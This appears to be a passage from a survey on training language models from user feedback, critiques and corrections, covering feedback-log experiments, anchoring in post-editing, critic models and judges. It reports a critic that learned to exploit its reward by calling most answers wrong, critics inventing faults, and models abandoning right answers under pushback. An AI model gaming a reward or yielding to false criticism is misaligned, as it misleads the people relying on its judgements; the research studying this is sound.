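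| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Selected conversations | Random conversations | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
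| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Apart from Qwen3-4B's 8-point rise on AlpacaEval, the gains are small. Qwen3-8B's 1.1-point gain on IFEval is about six of the test's 541 prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3 7B, gained at most 1.8 points on any test. Most of the improvement disappeared when the training used random conversations, so selecting conversations with signs of feedback seems to matter.

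The researchers also looked at what happens when the next message is irrelevant. After the model had written an email, one user asked for 27 times 4. The self-teacher's probabilities barely changed, so there was almost nothing to learn. However, a change of subject sometimes made the original words slightly more probable. If a user gives up on a bad answer and asks about something else, the method may therefore slightly reinforce that answer.

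Kleine Buening and colleagues report no test with hostile messages. They warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from malicious feedback, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction. LMSYS includes messages praising models for breaking safety rules, which shows that real logs contain such feedback even when nobody is trying to influence training.

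The method also tracks changes in a user's preferences. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, the model soon adapted. This is useful if the model serves only that user, but if thousands of people share it, her new preferences slightly change everyone's answers.

### Different updates for different messages

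Li and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting each message into separate points and deciding how far each should apply. V(x) is the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) is the subset that also satisfies point c.

- If V(x; c) = V(x), every valid answer has to satisfy the point, so it is a *fix*. Correcting a factual error is an example.
- If V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, the point is a *refinement*, such as a wish for an analogy from the kitchen.
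- If the point is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else, such as a poem, it leads to no update.

In the WildFB data for Qwen3-8B, 19 per cent of the points were fixes, 43 per cent were refinements and 38 per cent led to no update. The model being trained sorted the points into these categories, and a separate model agreed with 83 to 85 per cent of the labels in each.

Only the fixes change the model's default answers, through the same kind of self-distillation and with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A second set of weights, trained on the refinements, reads the request and the default answer, then either keeps the answer or proposes a change for the first model to make. Its training also needs examples of good answers to keep. Without them, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell to 72.2, well below the untrained model's.

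The researchers trained two models on 15,000 pieces of real feedback from WildFB. On the same data, they also ran SDPO, which applies one update to the whole message whatever it contains.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Ministral 3 14B: IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Whole messages, one update (SDPO) | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
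| Fixes and refinements both change the default | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fixes, with refinements handled separately | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Training that treated all messages alike left both models worse than they were before training, and each also lost nearly 2 points on MMLU-Pro. This contradicts the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues found with the same method and one of the same models. The two groups used different selections from WildChat, and even their AlpacaEval scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B differ by almost 5 points, so their set-ups clearly differed.

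Mixing different kinds of feedback may not be the only cause of the loss, because the SDPO version also lacked the penalty for moving away from the original model and learned from the points that Li and colleagues discard. The third and fourth rows provide a cleaner comparison. Letting refinements change the default removed almost all of the gain from the fixes for Qwen3-8B but made no clear difference for Ministral. The full method did best on both models, but unlike the versions in the other rows, it can revise an answer before the user sees it.

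### What the logs cannot show

None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of what users wrote. Li and colleagues compare ways of using the same messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare their trained models with untrained ones and with one fine-tuned on the logged answers, which did much worse. A more direct test would shuffle the follow-up messages so that each answer is paired with a reply from someone else's conversation. If training on the shuffled messages produced the same gains, the content of the feedback would not be the cause.

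None of the five studies gave a trained model back to real users. Suppose a company trains its model on complaints, and complaints then fall from 10 to 6 per 100 conversations. The answers may have improved, but dissatisfied users may also have left, or those who stayed may have learned to write clearer requests. To find out, the company would have to give the new model to a random half of its users and have reviewers compare random samples of answers from both halves, including answers that got no reply.

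## Studies of error and bias in critiques and corrections

So far, the librarian's edits and comments have mostly been right, but real editors leave mistakes in the drafts they correct, and critics complain about faults that don't exist. Training on such feedback may teach the model these errors along with the improvements.

### Drafts that shape their own corrections

People who edit a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Most measurements of this come from *post-editing*, in which translators correct machine output. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with ones written from scratch. The post-edited translations were simpler and more standardised, and followed the phrasing of the source language more closely. Toral suggests that the machine output primes the translator.

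Other studies measured how much of the draft editors kept. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), the word overlap between machine drafts and their edited versions was 0.78, where 1 means the same words. For human reference translations, it was 0.92. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated German-to-English passages. These figures don't prove anchoring, since a good draft needs few changes. They also depend heavily on the set-up. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators, for example, changed nearly every sentence.

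*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) gives better evidence that a poor draft leads to a poor correction. Professional translators produced worse final texts when they started from worse machine output. Experts in language technology edited output from the same systems, but starting from the weakest system's output did not seem to make their final texts worse. For both groups, automatic metrics showed very little improvement from the draft to the edited text.

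Suppose a draft notice gives the wrong closing time and the wrong date, and a librarian corrects only the date. Supervised fine-tuning on her version makes the wrong closing time more likely. DPO compares her version with the draft. If the closing time comes before the date, its probability is the same in both versions and cancels out, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises the mistake. If it comes after the date, the probabilities cancel only approximately, because the preceding text differs.

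If the developer repeatedly deploys the model and collects new edits, the mistakes that editors notice should become rarer, but the mistakes they always overlook will remain in the training data. The simplified style that Toral found may also remain.

Asking people to write from scratch would remove the draft's influence, but it takes longer, and the result may be harder for a model to imitate, as the human-written summaries probably were in the Reddit experiment. A self-teacher anchors on the student's first attempt in a similar way, but this is easier to fix because the developer can leave the attempt out of the teacher's prompt.

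### Invented and trivial faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers tested CriticGPT, a model they had trained to find bugs in code. It produced nitpicks and imaginary bugs much more often than human reviewers, but less often than ChatGPT. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people who worked alone. They produced nitpicks and imaginary bugs more often than people who worked alone, but less often than CriticGPT did by itself.

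The models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A critic often can't tell whether something is a bug, so reporting every suspected bug catches more real ones but also raises more false alarms. The researchers could trade one for the other by changing a penalty on the critique's length, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. The tradeoff isn't fixed, however, since CriticGPT caught more real bugs than ChatGPT and invented fewer.

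The right balance also depends on the quality of the answers. Suppose a critic flags 80 per cent of faulty sentences and 10 per cent of sound ones. If 20 in every 100 sentences are faulty, the critic correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 8 on average. If the model improves until only 2 in 100 are faulty, the same critic correctly flags 1.6 and wrongly flags 9.8. A critic that is useful early in training can therefore do harm later, even if its error rates stay the same.

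Models have also had trouble criticising their own answers. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that their largest model improved its answers more by revising them directly than by writing a critique first, according to *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023). One suggested explanation was that a better model's mistakes are harder for it to spot.

Models have since become much better at finding real errors, at least in tidy work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on student solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. When a solution contained one planted error and the student asked whether the work was correct, the models named the faulty step in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. The test was fairly easy, because one of the two kinds of error was always in step 1 and the other nearly always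 in step 2.

The same models were less reliable when the student insisted that correct work contained a mistake. Among problems that each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6 per cent of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 per cent of all the problems but confirmed only 78 per cent of the correct solutions. The student claimed that a professor and the answer key disagreed with the solution, so some doubt was reasonable, but a model that can solve the problem can also check the work. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask about correct work in neutral terms, so their results can't show how many of these solutions the models would have rejected without pressure.

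Training can encourage false criticism in a simpler way, when most of the answers in the training set are wrong. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), researchers trained a critic on a set in which about 75 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the critic learned to exploit the reward. A critic could get about three quarters of its verdicts right on such a set by calling every answer wrong. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers solved the problem.

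### Critics trained only on the final score

A developer can reward a critic whenever its critique leads to a better final answer. The developer then doesn't have to judge the critiques, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they are true.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic this way and had GPT-3 revise its answers in response. When asked to alphabetize lists of words, GPT-3 sorted 63.7 per cent of the lists correctly at first and 66.1 per cent after reading the critiques. The fixed instruction "Improve the answer" led to 65.9 per cent, so the critic's specific remarks added almost nothing in a single round. Before this training, when the critic had only learned to imitate critiques of artificial errors, its remarks reduced GPT-3's accuracy to 38.9 per cent. Training with the reward therefore changed the critic's effect from harmful to roughly neutral. The researchers saw little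 sign that the critiques had become less fluent, but this does not show that the critiques were accurate.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three such rewards with a 3-billion-parameter critic on school maths. One was based on whether the revised answer was right and another on how much it had improved. Both made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but left many wrong ones alone. The third gave 1 point for a wrong answer that became right and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. This made the critic too aggressive, so it helped repair more wrong answers but didn't effectively reduce the number of right ones that were spoiled. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

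A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has probability p of being right. If the critic approves, the model keeps its answer. If the critic objects, the model repairs a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability k. Under the first two rewards, objecting pays if (1 − p)c is greater than pk, which means

p < c / (c + k).

If c and k are equal, the critic should object when it rates the answer as more likely wrong than right. Under the third reward, spoiling a right answer loses only 0.2 points, so the threshold becomes c/(c + 0.2k), or about 83 per cent. A critic that gives an answer an 80 per cent chance of being right will therefore earn more, on average, by calling it wrong. A critic that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones assigns them all the same p, so it does best by approving everything or objecting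 to everything.

Xi and colleagues therefore train in two stages. They first reward the critic for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. They then add the reward for the revised answer to this first reward, and limit how far the critic can move from its first-stage version. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9 per cent on tasks like those in training and 5.7 per cent on others. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for accurate judgement and useful revision. Both methods depend on knowing whether the original answer was right, which limits them to tasks with checkable answers.

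Creative writing has no answer key, and a revision can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* by having Qwen3-8B revise the same answers with different feedback. A language model scored the results on WritingBench, where the first answers averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback on the first answer | Gain after revision |
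|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Same size, rewarded for better final answers | 2.11 |
| Same size, rewarded for valid critiques that the model followed with success | 2.78 |

Nearly half of the gain from the critic trained on final answers would have occurred without any critique. Critiques of other answers helped less than no critique at all, so the match between critique and answer clearly matters. (The experiments on user logs lacked this kind of shuffled comparison.)

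The last critic's reward depends on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the model acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. This critic worked best, but another language model judged whether the weaknesses were real. Kim and colleagues then trained the writing model on its revisions and had people compare its answers with those of a model trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic. People preferred the answers from the model trained on revisions from the last critic in 35 of 49 comparisons and had no preference in 7.

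### Giving in to false criticism

False criticism does more damage if the model acts on it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and ARC, which tests school science. Lee replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models then wrote a reply of limited length before choosing their final answer.

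| Model and test | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
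| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When they had room for a full reply, the Qwen models improved after a complaint that contained no information. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B corrected wrong answers about three times as often as it abandoned right ones. A model that switched at random among the four options would correct wrong answers only a third as often as it abandoned right ones, so Qwen3-4B was evidently working out the answer again. But it also abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 per cent confidence.

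Lee derives the same threshold as in the calculation for critics, with the model's accuracy in place of p, so objecting to every answer helps only if accuracy is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with full replies, the threshold is 76 per cent and the model's accuracy was 66 per cent. For OLMo-2 7B on ARC, the threshold is 74 per cent and the model's accuracy was about 77 per cent, which explains the estimated loss in the last row, although that loss is within the margin of error. As with the critic that flags sound sentences, the same objections become more harmful as the model improves.

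These models are small, and the truss experiment suggests that the best models of late 2026 rarely give in, at least on problems they can solve. But if a developer trains on refinements without checking them, a wrong answer enters the training data each time the model abandons a right one.

It is difficult to stop models from abandoning right answers without also making them less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it responds. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

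*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also found that instructions help some models, but not others, keep right answers. Without such an instruction, and after adjusting for other factors, the odds that a model kept a right answer were lower when the user stated a wrong belief than when the user stated a right one, by 78 per cent for Qwen, 29 per cent for DeepSeek and 83 per cent for Doubao.

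*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separately measuring whether a model keeps a right answer when the user provides no evidence and whether it corrects a wrong answer when the user provides evidence. A training method that improves the first could still be harmful if it worsens the second. *ReCrit* (2026) includes both in the training signal by scoring whether each answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after criticism.

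### Failing to use correct criticism

Models can also fail to benefit from near-perfect feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the right answer, and sometimes the full solution, and had it write feedback on wrong answers. A program removed the final answer from the feedback. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, then had up to 10 chances to correct each mistake.

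The models' accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 per cent below their targets on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 3 to 8 per cent below on hard science questions.

The researchers then classified the questions that the two Claude models never solved. On four of the tests, the models had failed to use clear and accurate feedback in 63 to 100 per cent of these cases. Most of the rest involved poor feedback. Another model did the classification, but it agreed with human annotators on 96 per cent of a sample. The 100 per cent figures on AIME come from very few problems, since the test has only 30.

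The content of the feedback still mattered a great deal. On AIME, detailed feedback raised the final accuracy of the three Llama models by 27 to 33 points over telling them only that they were wrong. Making the models choose answers they hadn't tried also helped, but it didn't close the gap. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between failures and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

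The same model can both give up right answers and fail to repair wrong ones. With full replies on MMLU, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and failed to repair 56.8 per cent of its wrong ones. A model can comply with a false objection by choosing any other answer, whereas acting on a true one requires finding the right answer. Even with correct critiques, GPT-3 ended up with only 75.9 per cent of its word lists in the right order.

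The two faults harm training in different ways. If the model doesn't use a correct critique, the critique is wasted, and a refinement that is still wrong can end up in the training data. If the model accepts a false critique, training can make an answer worse.

### Reasons that don't match the verdict

A critic can only describe faults that it notices and can put into words. The librarian may find a notice cold without being able to say why, so she writes only that it omits the date. Her rating might reflect both problems, but her critique mentions one. If all her critiques are like this, the model will learn to include dates but will keep writing cold notices.

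Model judges can choose the better of two responses without identifying the reasons human experts give. The clearest evidence comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to choose between two responses and list their reasons. They counted how many of the human experts' reasons appeared in each model's list. Even the best models matched only about 40 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini matched nearly 50 per cent fewer of the human reasons.

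In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly chose the second response. Human experts had faulted the first response for exceeding the limit and never mentioning the product, and o3 gave both reasons. But o3-mini praised the second response for its emojis and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters. A model trained on o3-mini's critique could learn to add the heading without shortening the text.

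Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons less like the human ones. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded reasons that matched the human ones, the match was 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for verdict-only training. They had removed vague and subjective comments from the human reasons, so this reward covers only faults that experts could state concretely, and not, for example, a notice's cold tone.

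A model judge's reasons are a poor guide to whether its verdict is right, because they usually support the verdict even when it is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators tried to infer model judges' verdicts from the judges' written reasons. When the verdict was wrong, the reasons pointed to it in 87 per cent of cases and to the right verdict in 2 per cent.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train judges without human-written justifications to imitate. The method scores each justification on whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important differences, and whether it supports the verdict. When several justifications reach the same correct verdict, DPO trains the judge to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 76.2 on RM-Bench, a test for judges, compared with 73.5 when trained on verdicts from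 the same data. The judges' verdicts also depended less on the order of the two responses. Other models do most of the scoring, so the judges could learn to miss the same errors those models miss.

### Ten per cent errors in ratings and corrections

Ratings have some of these problems too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters, and the models trained on their judgements, favour agreeable answers over correct ones. Sharma and colleagues think this is a cause of models giving in to users, although *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preference data are to blame. Switching from ratings to critiques won't help if the same people write the critiques and still favour agreeable answers.

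A rating can only make a response the model has already produced more or less likely. The main difference is that a person who writes a critique or correction also chooses how the response should change.

| Problem | Effect on a rating | Effect on a critique or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked fault | The score is too high | The fault stays in the text that the model imitates |
| Invented fault | The score is too low | The model may change something that was right |
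| Trivial fault | The score should fall only slightly | The model may treat it as a serious one |
| Fault that is hard to describe | The score can still fall | The critique may not mention it |
| Taste for agreeable answers | Agreeable answers get higher scores | The provider may also add flattery |
| False claim by the provider | The score may be wrong, but no text is added | The claim can become part of the training target |

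Suppose people mark library notices "pass" or "fail" and 10 per cent of the marks are flipped at random. If a share q of the marks for some type of notice should be passes, the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.8q. Two types with true pass rates of 80 and 60 per cent would have recorded rates of 74 and 58 per cent. The gap is smaller, but the order stays the same, as it would for any rate of random flips below 50 per cent.

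The flips mainly increase the number of ratings the developer needs. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each type of notice needs about 40 ratings without flips and about 68 with them. Ratings beyond that make the ranking still more reliable.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the librarians' corrections add the same false claim, that the library is open on Sundays. If p is the model's probability of making the claim, supervised fine-tuning minimises

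−0.1 log p − 0.9 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.1. The model learns to make the claim in about 10 per cent of its notices. As with the other limits on imitation, more data would not lower this rate.

The developer could have the model always choose its most probable text. This might remove the claim if it appeared equally often in every kind of notice. But if one branch wrote all the false corrections and the prompt named that branch, the claim would be the most probable text.

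Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. If every rater wrongly believed that the library opened on Sundays, they would all give lower ratings to notices that correctly listed it as closed. But if each faulty correction contained a different typing error, no single error would be common enough for the model to learn it well. The effect of errors depends on whether they are random or shared, as well as on the type of feedback.

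A developer can guard against false corrections by having other people rate them before training. If the raters know the opening hours, they would reject the notices that mention Sunday, and the developer could leave them out. Raters who don't know the hours would probably accept the claim.
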